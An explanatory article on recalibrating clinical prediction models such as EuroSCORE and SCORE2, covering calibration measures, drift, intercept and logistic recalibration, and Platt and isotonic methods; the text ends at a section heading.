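# Recalibrating clinical risk scores: adjusting coefficients, combining models and updating over time

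## Risk scores, ranking and calibration

A clinical risk score, or clinical prediction model, is a formula that turns a patient's characteristics into the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days of an operation or a heart attack in the next ten years. Doctors use risk scores to plan surgery, counsel patients and decide who should have a treatment. Health services use them to forecast demand and compare hospitals. Researchers build a score from the records of patients whose outcomes they already know, and clinicians may then use it for years, often in other hospitals and countries. The probabilities tend to become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, a European score for death after heart surgery, came to predict more than twice the mortality that surgeons observed, as Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) describe in *Perioperative risk scores*. It still ranked patients by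 risk about as well as before. Recalibration corrects the probabilities of an existing score, which avoids the need to build a new one.

### From risk factors to a probability

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the usual kind of score is a logistic regression model. It adds up risk factors on a scale of log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −1.4. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Log-odds can take any value, so the formula can keep adding risk factors without ever producing a risk of 104%:

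log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is one fact about the patient, each β is a coefficient (the weight of that fact), and α is a constant. The weighted sum β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ is the linear predictor. Some statisticians count α as part of it; Su, Jaki and colleagues, in *A review of statistical updating methods for clinical prediction models* (2018), keep it apart, which makes it easier to see what a correction changes. One more step turns the log-odds back into a probability:

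p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + linear predictor))

An invented score for death after heart surgery has a constant of −5 and adds 0.6 for each decade of age above 60, 0.8 for kidney disease and 1.3 for an emergency operation. A 75-year-old with kidney disease who needs an emergency operation has a linear predictor of 0.9 + 0.8 + 1.3 = 3.0 and log-odds of −5 + 3 = −2. The odds are e^−2, or 0.135, and the probability is 0.135/1.135, about 12%. If the same patient could wait for a planned operation, the log-odds would be −3.3 and the risk 3.6%.

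The coefficient of 1.3 for an emergency multiplies anyone's odds by about 3.7, but the increase in percentage points depends on the patient's starting risk. It adds more than eight points to this patient's risk, while a healthy 60-year-old's rises from 0.7% to 2.4%. The constant absorbs everything the score leaves out, such as the quality of anaesthesia and intensive care in the years when the researchers collected their data.

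### Ranking

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the C-statistic for yes-or-no outcomes. If the outcome is death, the AUC is calculated by pairing every patient who died with every patient who survived and finding the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions.

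Suppose a score assigns ten patients risks of 49, 47, 45, 43, 41, 39, 37, 35, 33 and 31%, and only the two with the highest risks die. Both had a higher predicted risk than every survivor, so the AUC is 1. However, the predicted risks add up to four deaths, twice the number that occurred. The average predicted risk was 38% among the survivors and 48% among the two who died. One patient either dies or doesn't, so a single outcome can't show that a prediction of 49% was wrong. But if the same pattern held in ten thousand patients, with a thousand at each predicted value, all ten probabilities would be wrong, eight of them far too high and two far too low.

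Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a score that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery, but the AUC would not change.

### Measuring calibration

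Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event frequencies. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. For the ten patients, this ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the score overestimates risk.

The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error in log-odds. Statisticians take new patients with known outcomes and fit

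log-odds of the outcome = a + predicted log-odds

in which only a can move. The ideal value of a is 0, and a negative value means overestimation. For the ten patients a is about −0.99. Adding it to every patient's log-odds brings the expected deaths down to two, though the patient at the top now has a predicted risk of 26% and the patient at the bottom 14%, which is still a poor description of who died.

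What remains is an error of spread, and the calibration slope measures it. The fit now includes a multiplier:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds

The slope b should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and a at zero, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. If the slope is above 1, the predictions are not extreme enough. The ten patients are an unusual case because the score separates those who died from those who survived so cleanly that no finite slope is large enough to give the best fit.

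A score can pass one of these checks and fail another. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Ranking and spread were both good (AUC 0.91, slope 0.93), but the predicted risks were too low (observed-to-expected ratio 1.23, intercept 0.81). Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, show the reverse with a score for death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642. Total observed and expected deaths agreed almost exactly (ratio 1.01) and the AUC was 0.81, but the slope was 0.72, a problem that comparing the totals alone would have missed.

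A calibration curve shows where on the scale such errors lie by plotting the observed frequency of the outcome against the predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated score lies on the diagonal. Riley and colleagues' curve stays close to the diagonal up to a predicted risk of about 15%, but above 20% the score overestimates mortality. Many studies plot a few points for groups of patients instead of a smooth curve, which would have hidden the size of this error. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a calibration curve, and accept the intercept and slope alone in smaller samples. However, an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve near the diagonal.

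### Where the probability itself matters

A clinic that has 50 places and wants to fill them with the patients at highest risk needs only a ranking, but most other uses of a risk score need an accurate probability. The clearest example is a patient deciding whether to consent to an operation, who wants to know whether the risk of dying is 4% or 12%. Knowing that it is higher than another patient's is not much help. Similarly, overestimating the chance of a live birth gives couples considering in vitro fertilisation false hope, however well the model ranks them.

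The choice between treatments can also depend on the predicted risk. Some people with kidney failure have dialysis through a catheter in the abdomen, and if the abdomen becomes infected, doctors must decide whether to keep treating the infection or remove the catheter. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of scores for this infection, describes how inaccurate predictions could lead to the wrong decision. If a score predicts a 60% risk of treatment failure when the true risk is 30%, doctors could remove the catheter needlessly and permanently end this form of dialysis. If it predicts 20% when the true risk is 50%, they could delay a removal the patient needs.

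Guidelines often recommend treatment above a fixed risk threshold, so calibration errors change how many people are treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a test of two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in two million patients. The scores had almost the same AUC, 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Net benefit, which subtracts unneeded treatments (weighted by their harm) from true positives, quantifies such errors.

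Errors in expected deaths distort comparisons between hospitals. If 3.5% of a hospital's heart patients die, an outdated score that predicts 5% makes its mortality look 30% lower than expected. If a current national standard would predict 2.5% for the same patients, the hospital's mortality is actually 40% higher than expected. The United States Veterans Affairs system, which has about 550,000 acute admissions a year, uses risk-adjusted mortality to identify hospitals with more deaths than predicted. It recalibrates its model every year, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*.

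### Why calibration drifts

Calibration drift is the loss of calibration over time after a score goes into use. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the AUC often stays acceptable. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, reports that calibration intercepts and slopes changed substantially while the AUC remained acceptable for extended periods.

**Changed baseline risk.** Suppose better intensive care halves every heart patient's odds of dying. This subtracts 0.69 from each patient's log-odds, so the 75-year-old's risk falls from 12% to about 6%. The calibration intercept moves to −0.69, the slope stays at 1 and the AUC hardly changes. The simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* showed the same pattern. As the event rate rose or fell, the intercept of a model that was never updated moved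 further from 0 at each step, while its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1 and its ranking matched that of the updated models.

**Changed patient mix.** If surgeons start to operate on older patients and the coefficient for age is right, the score gives those patients higher risks and stays calibrated. Its AUC changes, because the AUC depends on how widely the patients' risks spread, and similar patients are harder to rank. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, derives this for prognosis, where present characteristics help to cause a future outcome. The paper shows the reverse for diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. When a disease becomes more common, the symptoms of the sick and the healthy stay the same, so the AUC stays the same and the calibration intercept changes. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical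 AI Healthy*, give the example of a sepsis model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate that underpredicts in one with 20%. On van Amsterdam's assumptions, its calibration intercept there would be about 0.81.

Van Amsterdam checked the theory on 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models and found, as expected, that the AUC of prognostic models varied more. Only 11 of the models were diagnostic, so the claim about diagnostic models is supported mostly by the mathematics and a simulation. The theory also assumes that the score was originally correct and that no unmeasured risk factor changes along with the measured ones. If the new patients are both older and frailer, and the score doesn't include frailty, the intercept rises.

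The raw event rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's predictions will be too high or too low. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries built on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, its predictions were too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63), even though 44% of patients there had the disease.

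**Changed effects of predictors.** If emergency surgery became safer while planned surgery stayed the same, the 1.3 in the invented score would be too large, emergency patients would rank too high, and the AUC would fall. When most effects weaken together, the slope drops below 1 and the AUC drops with it. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data* validated a model for deep vein thrombosis and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between slope and C-statistic. When some effects grow and others shrink, the slope may barely move. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of an intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between eras. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the slope of the whole model stayed near 1, the ranking held, and only the intercept moved.

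A calibration slope below 1 can come from overfitting rather than drift. Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the development sample, and it lowers the slope the first time anyone tests the score on new patients. Drift shows as a change in the slope between one period and the next.

**Changed recording of data.** If a hospital starts identifying kidney disease from a routine blood test instead of doctors' notes, many patients with mild disease would gain the 0.8 that the score adds for it. The score would then overestimate their risk, although their health had not changed. Changes in recording can raise or lower the intercept, slope and AUC, depending on which predictor they affect and how. In the simulations of *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, measuring predictors differently when building and testing a model affected every measure of performance,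 most of all in models with a single predictor. More careful measurement can also worsen performance, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) warn in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because the coefficients were estimated from data measured the old way. It is unclear how much changes in recording matter compared with changes in the patients themselves, but in *Validation is not enough* missing inputs and delayed data were more strongly associated with lost calibration than demographic changes were.

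### Three families of correction

Su and colleagues sort the remedies into three families, all of which need data on new patients with known outcomes. Coefficient updating adjusts one existing score by re-estimating only the constant (an intercept update), the constant and one common multiplier for all coefficients (logistic recalibration), or the individual coefficients (refitting). Meta-models combine several existing scores into one. Dynamic updating corrects a score continuously as outcomes arrive, so its coefficients vary with time. An intercept update preserves the ranking of patients, and so does logistic recalibration with a positive multiplier, because the same constant and multiplier apply to every patient. Refitting can reorder patients, which may improve or worsen the ranking. So can a meta-model, since the scores it combines may rank patients differently. With dynamic updating,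 the order can change from one update to the next, and Su and colleagues doubt that clinicians will readily accept a score whose recommendations may differ from day to day.

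## EuroSCORE in Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden: correction with one or two numbers

Surgeons in eight European countries recorded the data for the first EuroSCORE between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*. The score appeared in 1999 and drew on 14,781 patients at 128 centres. A doctor added up points for age, previous heart surgery and other risk factors, and read the total as a percentage risk of death. This method underestimated the risk for the sickest patients, as *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* explains, so in 2003 the developers published the logistic EuroSCORE, a logistic regression model based on the same data.

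### Overestimation in Britain and the Netherlands

Between April 2001 and March 2011, the national database for England and Wales recorded 317,292 heart operations. The patients' mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2. Isolated coronary bypass, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries and is one of the safer heart operations, fell from 67.5% of procedures to 51.2%. The average risk predicted by the logistic EuroSCORE therefore rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but actual hospital mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The observed-to-expected ratio dropped from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the score predicted nearly three deaths for every one that occurred. The score's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

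The score allows for age, so the older patient mix was not the cause. Patients with the same score had become less likely to die. Figures for narrower age groups in *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers Britain from 2002 to 2016, support this. The mean logistic EuroSCORE of patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Among patients of 80 and over, the score rose from 14.2% to 15.0% and mortality fell from 8.9% to 4.4%. In both groups, observed mortality fell from about 65% of the prediction to under 30%. Changing the constant can correct for an improvement that is similar in size across different kinds of patient.

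The developers rebuilt the score instead. For *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) collected data on 22,381 new patients from 154 hospitals in 43 countries during twelve weeks of 2010. Of these patients, 3.9% died, while the logistic EuroSCORE predicted 7.57%. The new score has new coefficients and some new risk factors. For example, it replaces the blood creatinine level with an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, and it grades the size of the operation more finely. In 5,553 patients set aside at random for testing, EuroSCORE II predicted 3.95% mortality and 4.18% died, with an AUC of 0.81. Those patients came from the same hospitals and twelve weeks as the rest, so the test could not show how the score would perform elsewhere.

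In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) applied EuroSCORE II to 103,404 Dutch procedures from 2013 to 2019, divided into three-month blocks. The score overestimated mortality in every block. The observed-to-expected ratio ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 and the calibration intercept from −0.81 to −0.02. The slope stayed around 1 (0.85 to 1.21) and the AUC averaged 0.86. Urgent and emergency operations made up 44% of the Dutch procedures, against 23% in the data used to develop EuroSCORE II, yet a smaller share of patients died (2.8% against 3.9%).

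Unlike the British error, the Dutch error did not grow. The score was too high for Dutch patients from the start, and calibration did not get worse over the seven years even though the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%. Much of the variation between quarters was probably random. An average quarter had only 103 deaths, so the 28 quarterly ratios would range by chance from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 even if nothing real had changed. Correcting the score to match each quarter's ratio would therefore mostly adjust for random variation.

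Some of the Dutch overestimation may also come from missing data. The grade of heart failure symptoms was missing for 30% of patients, and van Dijk and colleagues filled the gaps by statistical imputation. They point out that doctors often leave this field empty because the patient has no symptoms. If the imputation assigned symptoms to some of those patients, it also raised their predicted risks.

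### Changing the constant

Let L be a patient's old log-odds, the constant α plus the linear predictor, and let logit(p) stand for log(p/(1 − p)). The intercept update adds one number, a, to everybody's log-odds:

logit(p′) = a + L

To estimate a, statisticians run a logistic regression on the updating data with L as an offset, which is a term whose coefficient stays at 1. The regression picks the value of a that makes the observed outcomes most probable. If y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, the logarithm of that probability is a sum over all patients:

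Σ [ y(a + L) − log(1 + e^(a + L)) ]

Differentiating with respect to a gives Σ(y − p′), and at the maximum this must be zero. So

Σ p′ = Σ y

The best a is the value that makes the expected number of deaths equal the observed number. The score's new constant is α + a, and the coefficients don't change. The same regression estimates the calibration intercept, so anyone who has already calculated that intercept has the correction.

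If every patient had the same risk, *a* would be the log-odds of the observed mortality minus the log-odds of the predicted mortality. For the last British year (2.8% observed, 7.6% predicted), that gives −1.05. When risks vary, *a* lies a little further from zero and a computer finds it by trial and improvement. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.9% of 1,486 heart surgery patients at a hospital in Bogotá died, while EuroSCORE II had predicted 3.1%. Here *a* is positive, with the subtraction giving 0.99 and the full regression 1.03.

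Estimating a takes only a modest amount of data. When deaths are uncommon, its standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. With 100 deaths, a is therefore known to within about ±0.2, so the corrected odds could still be about 20% off. The Bogotá estimate, from 117 deaths, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.23.

A comparison of six updating methods in British bypass patients gave a shift of a = −0.99. Adding this to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^−0.99, or 0.37. A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 0.111, so the new odds are 0.041 and the new risk is 4.0%. The table compares this with a cruder correction, which multiplies the risk itself by 0.37.

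| Old predicted risk | Odds × 0.37 (a = −0.99) | Risk × 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.75% | 0.74% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 40% | 19.9% | 14.8% |

For low risks the two columns are almost the same, because a low risk is nearly equal to its odds. At 40% they differ by five percentage points, which could matter to a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

### Multiplying by the observed-to-expected ratio

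The cruder correction is easy to apply, because a registry can calculate the observed-to-expected ratio from two totals and publish it as a factor by which any hospital can multiply its predictions. Nobody needs to fit a regression or have access to patients' records. As with an intercept update, the average prediction matches the observed rate by construction.

Multiplying predicted risks by a factor goes wrong at high risks, most visibly when the factor is above 1. EuroSCORE II gave one Bogotá patient a risk of 52.8%. Multiplying that by the hospital's ratio of 2.50 gives 132%, while the intercept update, which adds 1.03 to the log-odds, gives 76%. The Bogotá patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more allow a rough test of the two corrections. Their average predicted risk was 16.8%, and 32.8% of them died. The factor would raise the average to 42% and the intercept update to about 36%,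 which is closer. However, this group had only 61 patients and 20 deaths, and the confidence interval for its ratio (1.26 to 3.03) includes 2.50. Among patients with a predicted risk below 2%, 3.1% died, and the factor was slightly closer, giving 3.3% against 3.6% for the intercept update. These data therefore favour the intercept update only weakly. The better argument for it is that it always gives a risk between 0 and 100%.

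Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues also tested whether an intercept update lasts. They estimated the new intercept on patients from 2019 to 2021 and applied it to those from 2022 to early 2026. This lowered the later patients' ratio from 2.97 to 1.33 without any loss of discrimination, and re-estimating every coefficient added little (AUC 0.736 against 0.727). Most of the remaining error came from one year, 2022, when mortality reached 12.6% and the uncorrected ratio 4.33, which could not have been predicted from the earlier patients.

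A single constant also applies the same correction to groups of patients whose predictions are off by different amounts. In the Dutch data, EuroSCORE II predicted 1.5 to 1.6% mortality for isolated bypass, and 1.0 to 1.1% of patients died, about two-thirds of the prediction. For mitral valve surgery it predicted 5.1 to 6.5%, and 4.4 to 5.0% died, about four-fifths. One constant for all Dutch heart surgery would leave predicted risks a little too high for bypass patients and too low for mitral patients.

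### Changing the spread as well

Sometimes the slope needs correcting more than the constant does. The additive EuroSCORE of 1999 is still in use, and in Bogotá its slope was 1.94, so its predictions were far too bunched together. It underestimated risk slightly in low-risk patients and badly in high-risk ones. Yet its observed-to-expected ratio for isolated bypass was 1.03, which on its own would make the score seem to need no correction. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues suggest that the hospital's unusually high mortality partly offset the outdated score's tendency to overestimate risk.

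Logistic recalibration corrects the constant and the spread together by fitting

logit(p′) = A + B × linear predictor

A replaces the old constant α. B multiplies every coefficient by the same amount. The fit has two conditions to satisfy, one for each unknown:

Σ p′ = Σ y  and  Σ (linear predictor × p′) = Σ (linear predictor × y)

The first makes the predicted total number of deaths match the observed total, as before. The second makes the average linear predictor of the patients who died equal the average expected under the corrected score. If the deaths occur lower on the scale than the old score predicted, B is below 1, which pulls the predictions closer together.

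B equals the calibration slope. The calibration test fits the log-odds as a + b(α + linear predictor), which expands to (a + bα) + b × linear predictor, so B = b and A = a + bα. Here a is estimated together with the slope, so it generally differs from the calibration intercept, which is estimated with the slope fixed at 1.

Suppose a hospital recalibrates the invented score from the previous section, whose constant was −5, and finds A = −4.6 and B = 0.8. The coefficients for age, kidney disease and an emergency become 0.48, 0.64 and 1.04. For the 75-year-old emergency patient with kidney disease, whose linear predictor was 3.0, the new log-odds are −4.6 + 0.8 × 3.0 = −2.2, and the predicted risk falls from 11.9% to 10.0%. For a 90-year-old with the same two problems, it falls from 25% to 18.5%. For a healthy 60-year-old having a planned operation, it rises from 0.7% to 1.0%. The recalibration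 lowers predicted risks above 4.7%, where the linear predictor is 2, and raises those below it. Changing only the intercept could not do this, because it moves every patient's predicted risk in the same direction.

Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for updating a risk prediction model for cardiac surgery*, applied logistic recalibration to EuroSCORE II in a national Dutch cohort and reported a significant improvement without the risk of overfitting. That is a fair description of two numbers estimated on a whole country's operations, but it is less safe for a single hospital. Özçelik and Vural (2026), in *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, checked EuroSCORE II on 1,493 planned bypass operations in Istanbul, with 44 deaths. The slope was 1.008, but its confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.35. A different sample with 44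 deaths could easily have given the same hospital a slope of 0.75, and recalibrating with it would have squeezed together predictions that had the right spread. The intercept was 0.385, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.69, entirely above 0. The sensible course for a hospital in that position is to change the constant and leave B at 1 until it has data on more deaths.

### Why the ranking stays the same

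If two patients have linear predictors u and v, with u greater than v, logistic recalibration gives them log-odds of A + Bu and A + Bv. The difference, B(u − v), is positive whenever B is positive. Probability rises with log-odds, so the patient with the higher risk before the correction still has the higher risk after it. This holds for every pair of patients, so the AUC stays exactly the same. The intercept update is the case where B = 1.

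Recalibration keeps the order of patients' risks only if B is positive. If B is 0, everyone has the same risk and the AUC is 0.5. If B is negative, the order reverses and an AUC of 0.8 becomes 0.2. A negative B would mean that patients with the lowest predicted risks die most often, and no recalibration can fix such a score. Multiplying risks by a positive factor also keeps the order, unless risks above 100% are capped at 100%, which makes those patients tie.

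The proof assumes that every patient gets the same A and B, so it doesn't apply to a pooled group of patients who received different corrections. In the Dutch quarter with the lowest intercept (−0.81), a patient with an original risk of 10% would get 4.7%. In Bogotá, with an intercept of 1.03, a patient with an original risk of 5% would get 12.8%. The corrections reverse the order of these two patients. The order within the Netherlands and within Bogotá stays the same, and so does the AUC in each. The AUC of the combined group does change, and it would probably rise, because patients in Bogotá died more often than their scores predicted.

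The same thing happens when a study recalibrates year by year and then calculates one AUC for the whole period. An increase in a pooled AUC means that mortality differed between hospitals or years and that the corrections captured the difference. It isn't evidence that the score has become better at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive within one hospital.

### Dutch numbers tested in Sweden

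*Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (Roefs, Sartipy and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent application of logistic recalibration to EuroSCORE II. Despite its title, it does not re-estimate the original coefficients individually. It estimates a new constant and one coefficient for the old linear predictor, using 45,016 planned and urgent isolated bypass operations performed in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The recalibrated score was better calibrated than the original on 16,374 Swedish operations of the same type and period. This is a more demanding test than a random split of one dataset, since no Swedish patients were used in the estimation. The study covers two wealthy northern European countries and one type of operation.

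Roefs and colleagues also added an interaction between age and sex, which lets the effect of age differ between men and women. It improved the model only marginally, to a C-statistic of 0.80. They describe the discrimination of the refitted score as similar to the original's in the Dutch patients and as improved in the Swedish ones. Any improvement must have come from the interaction changing how some men and women ranked by predicted risk, because a new constant and a single multiplier can't change the AUC, as proved above. With more than 45,000 patients, one extra coefficient added little risk of overfitting.

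EuroSCORE II can overestimate risk for one outcome and underestimate it for another in similar patients. It predicts death in the hospital where the operation took place, whereas Roefs and colleagues wanted to predict death within 120 days. Among 14,118 Swedish patients who had isolated bypass surgery between 2012 and 2017, deaths within 30 days were 0.58 of the number that EuroSCORE II predicted. Over 120 days, the original EuroSCORE II tended to underestimate risk in high-risk patients, according to CTSNet's *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality after coronary artery bypass*. In the subset of hospitals with 90-day follow-up, Nashef and colleagues found that 4.8% of patients died in hospital and 6.3% died either in hospital or within 90 days. A recalibrated constant is therefore valid only for the outcome used to estimate it.

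### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Many machine-learning models produce a number that ranks patients but is not a probability. For example, a support vector machine gives each patient a distance from a boundary between the sick and the healthy. Other models produce numbers between 0 and 1 that are too extreme. The usual remedies are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Both need data from patients outside the training set, because a model's predictions tend to be too extreme for the patients it was trained on.

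Platt scaling puts a logistic regression on top of the raw score s:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(A + Bs))

Platt scaling is logistic recalibration with s in place of the linear predictor, and the two are identical if s is already on the log-odds scale. The proof about ranking also applies, so Platt scaling keeps the order of patients as long as B is positive. Like logistic recalibration, it is limited to bending the predictions along one S-shaped curve.

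Isotonic regression finds the function that best fits the outcomes among all those that never decrease as the raw score rises, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose that, of six patients ordered from lowest to highest raw score, the third, fifth and sixth died. Because the third patient died and the fourth survived, the risk would fall as the score rose, so the method merges those two patients and gives each their average, 50%. The fitted risks are 0, 0, 50, 50, 100 and 100%.

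Isotonic regression produces a staircase of risks, with the same risk for all patients on a step. It never gives a lower-scoring patient a higher risk than a higher-scoring one, but it creates ties, and a tied pair counts as half in the AUC. In the example, eight of the nine pairs of a death and a survivor were in the right order before the correction (AUC 0.89). The correction turned the one wrong pair into a tie, which raised the AUC to 0.94. This gain is partly misleading, because the method used the outcomes to place the ties. In new patients the steps can hide real differences in risk and lower the AUC. The example also produces implausible risks of exactly 0% and 100%, each based on only two patients. With thousands of patients the steps become narrow and the problem fades, but with dozens it remains.

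In a small study of models that identify chronic kidney disease, recalibration seemed to work at one hospital but failed on patients from elsewhere. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models on data from 400 patients at a hospital in India and used 60 of those patients to fit the corrections. Eniolade measured error as the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency across ten bands of risk. Isotonic regression cut the gap from 0.345 to 0.022 for the logistic regression model, and to 0.000 for another model. When Eniolade applied the best version of each model to 97 patients from Boston, the gaps were between 0.68 and 0.76.

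The corrections don't fully explain the poor results in Boston. Kidney disease was much rarer there than in the Indian group (24% against 62.5%), and seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values. The AUC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing, and a method that keeps patients in the same order can't improve it. Platt scaling also raised the support vector machine's error on the Indian test patients from 0.031 to 0.307. Eniolade suspects that this model's scores did not rise steadily with risk, but that is hard to reconcile with its perfect AUC on the same patients. It seems more likely that 60 patients were too few to fit the curve, especially when the model separates the sick from the healthy so completely.

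### The direction of the error is local

Studies from 2026 show that heart surgery scores do not always come to overestimate risk as care improves, although the British and Dutch results might suggest it. *Validation of EuroSCORE II in post–cardiac surgery patients in a tertiary institution* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the score on 4,180 patients at a Hong Kong hospital. EuroSCORE II had an AUC of 0.829, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed deaths in groups of patients with similar risk, showed no significant difference. The logistic EuroSCORE clearly failed the same test.

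A weakness of the Hong Kong study is that it relies on this test. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues do not use it to judge calibration because its result depends strongly on sample size, and in a small group a real error may go undetected because there are too few patients. In the Hong Kong study, the predictions also explained 98.7% of the variation in mortality for EuroSCORE II and 99.1% for the logistic EuroSCORE. The logistic EuroSCORE did better on this measure despite its poor calibration, because predictions that are always double the observed mortality still rise and fall with it. For the mixed group of "other procedures", EuroSCORE II had its best AUC (0.872) but was poorly calibrated.

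EuroSCORE II underestimated deaths at two Istanbul hospitals. Özçelik and Vural counted 44 deaths where it predicted 30.57, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 1.44. Buğra, Mutu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery*, studied 821 patients who had another heart operation through a previously opened breastbone. Of these, 22.8% died, and the ratio was 1.46. EuroSCORE II already counts previous heart surgery as a risk factor, but that factor did not capture the full risk of these operations at this hospital. The error was larger among patients with a predicted risk of 10 to 20%, where about twice as many died as predicted (ratio 2.06).

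| Patients | Number | Observed-to-expected ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, all heart surgery, 2013–2019 | 103,404 | 0.50 to 0.95 by quarter | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Sweden, isolated bypass, 2012–2017 | 14,118 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Istanbul, planned bypass, 2020–2025 | 1,493 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| Istanbul, reoperations, 2010–2025 | 821 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Bogotá, all heart surgery, 2019–2026 | 1,486 | 2.50 | 0.74 |

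A correction from one place can therefore make predictions worse in another. If the Istanbul bypass surgeons adopted a Dutch factor of 0.7, their ratio of observed to predicted deaths would go from 1.44 to about 2.1. A local correction avoids this, but it has to be estimated from local deaths, and the estimate can be imprecise. The confidence interval for the Istanbul bypass patients' ratio is 1.05 to 1.93.

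Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues recommend local recalibration before the Bogotá hospital uses these scores to counsel patients or to compare its results with those of other hospitals. Local recalibration makes sense for counselling, since patients want to know their risk at that hospital, but it defeats the purpose of comparison. The intercept update sets expected deaths equal to observed deaths, so a hospital that recalibrates on its own patients gets a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1 in those patients whether its care is excellent or poor. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues can't say how much of their excess mortality comes from altitude, the high share of urgent operations (81%) or local care, and a constant estimated at that one hospital would absorb the effects of all three. To compare its hospitals, a country needs a national constant that applies to all of them.

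### The status of EuroSCORE 3

The original EuroSCORE was in use for more than a decade before EuroSCORE II replaced it, and EuroSCORE II is now older than the original was at that point. In July 2026, the official website listed EuroSCORE 3 as still in development. Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge, which maintains the score, was looking for partners to support the work and promised a larger, more accurate model that reflects current patients and practice. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a review from the same month, describes EuroSCORE 3 as already developed, but the official site has no calculator for it. The current calculator there is EuroSCORE II, and the additive and logistic versions from 1999 and 2003 are still available.

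## SCORE2: recalibration from population statistics

The corrections for Dutch and Colombian heart surgery used hospital records of which patients died. Estimating a healthy person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is harder, because researchers would have to follow thousands of healthy people for a decade. Many countries have never run such a cohort study on a representative sample, but most have death rates by cause and surveys of blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. SCORE2, a European risk score, takes the weights of its risk factors from cohorts in some countries and the level of risk in each part of Europe from population statistics.

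*SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration, 2021) presents a score designed for people aged 40 to 69 without diabetes or earlier cardiovascular disease. It predicts the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death from age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure, and total and HDL cholesterol. Its predecessor, SCORE, counted only deaths and relied on cohorts recruited before 1986. The European Society of Cardiology recommends SCORE2 in its prevention guidelines, and its updated advice on cholesterol (ESC, 2025) also recommends the score for decisions about lipid treatment.

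### The uncorrected score

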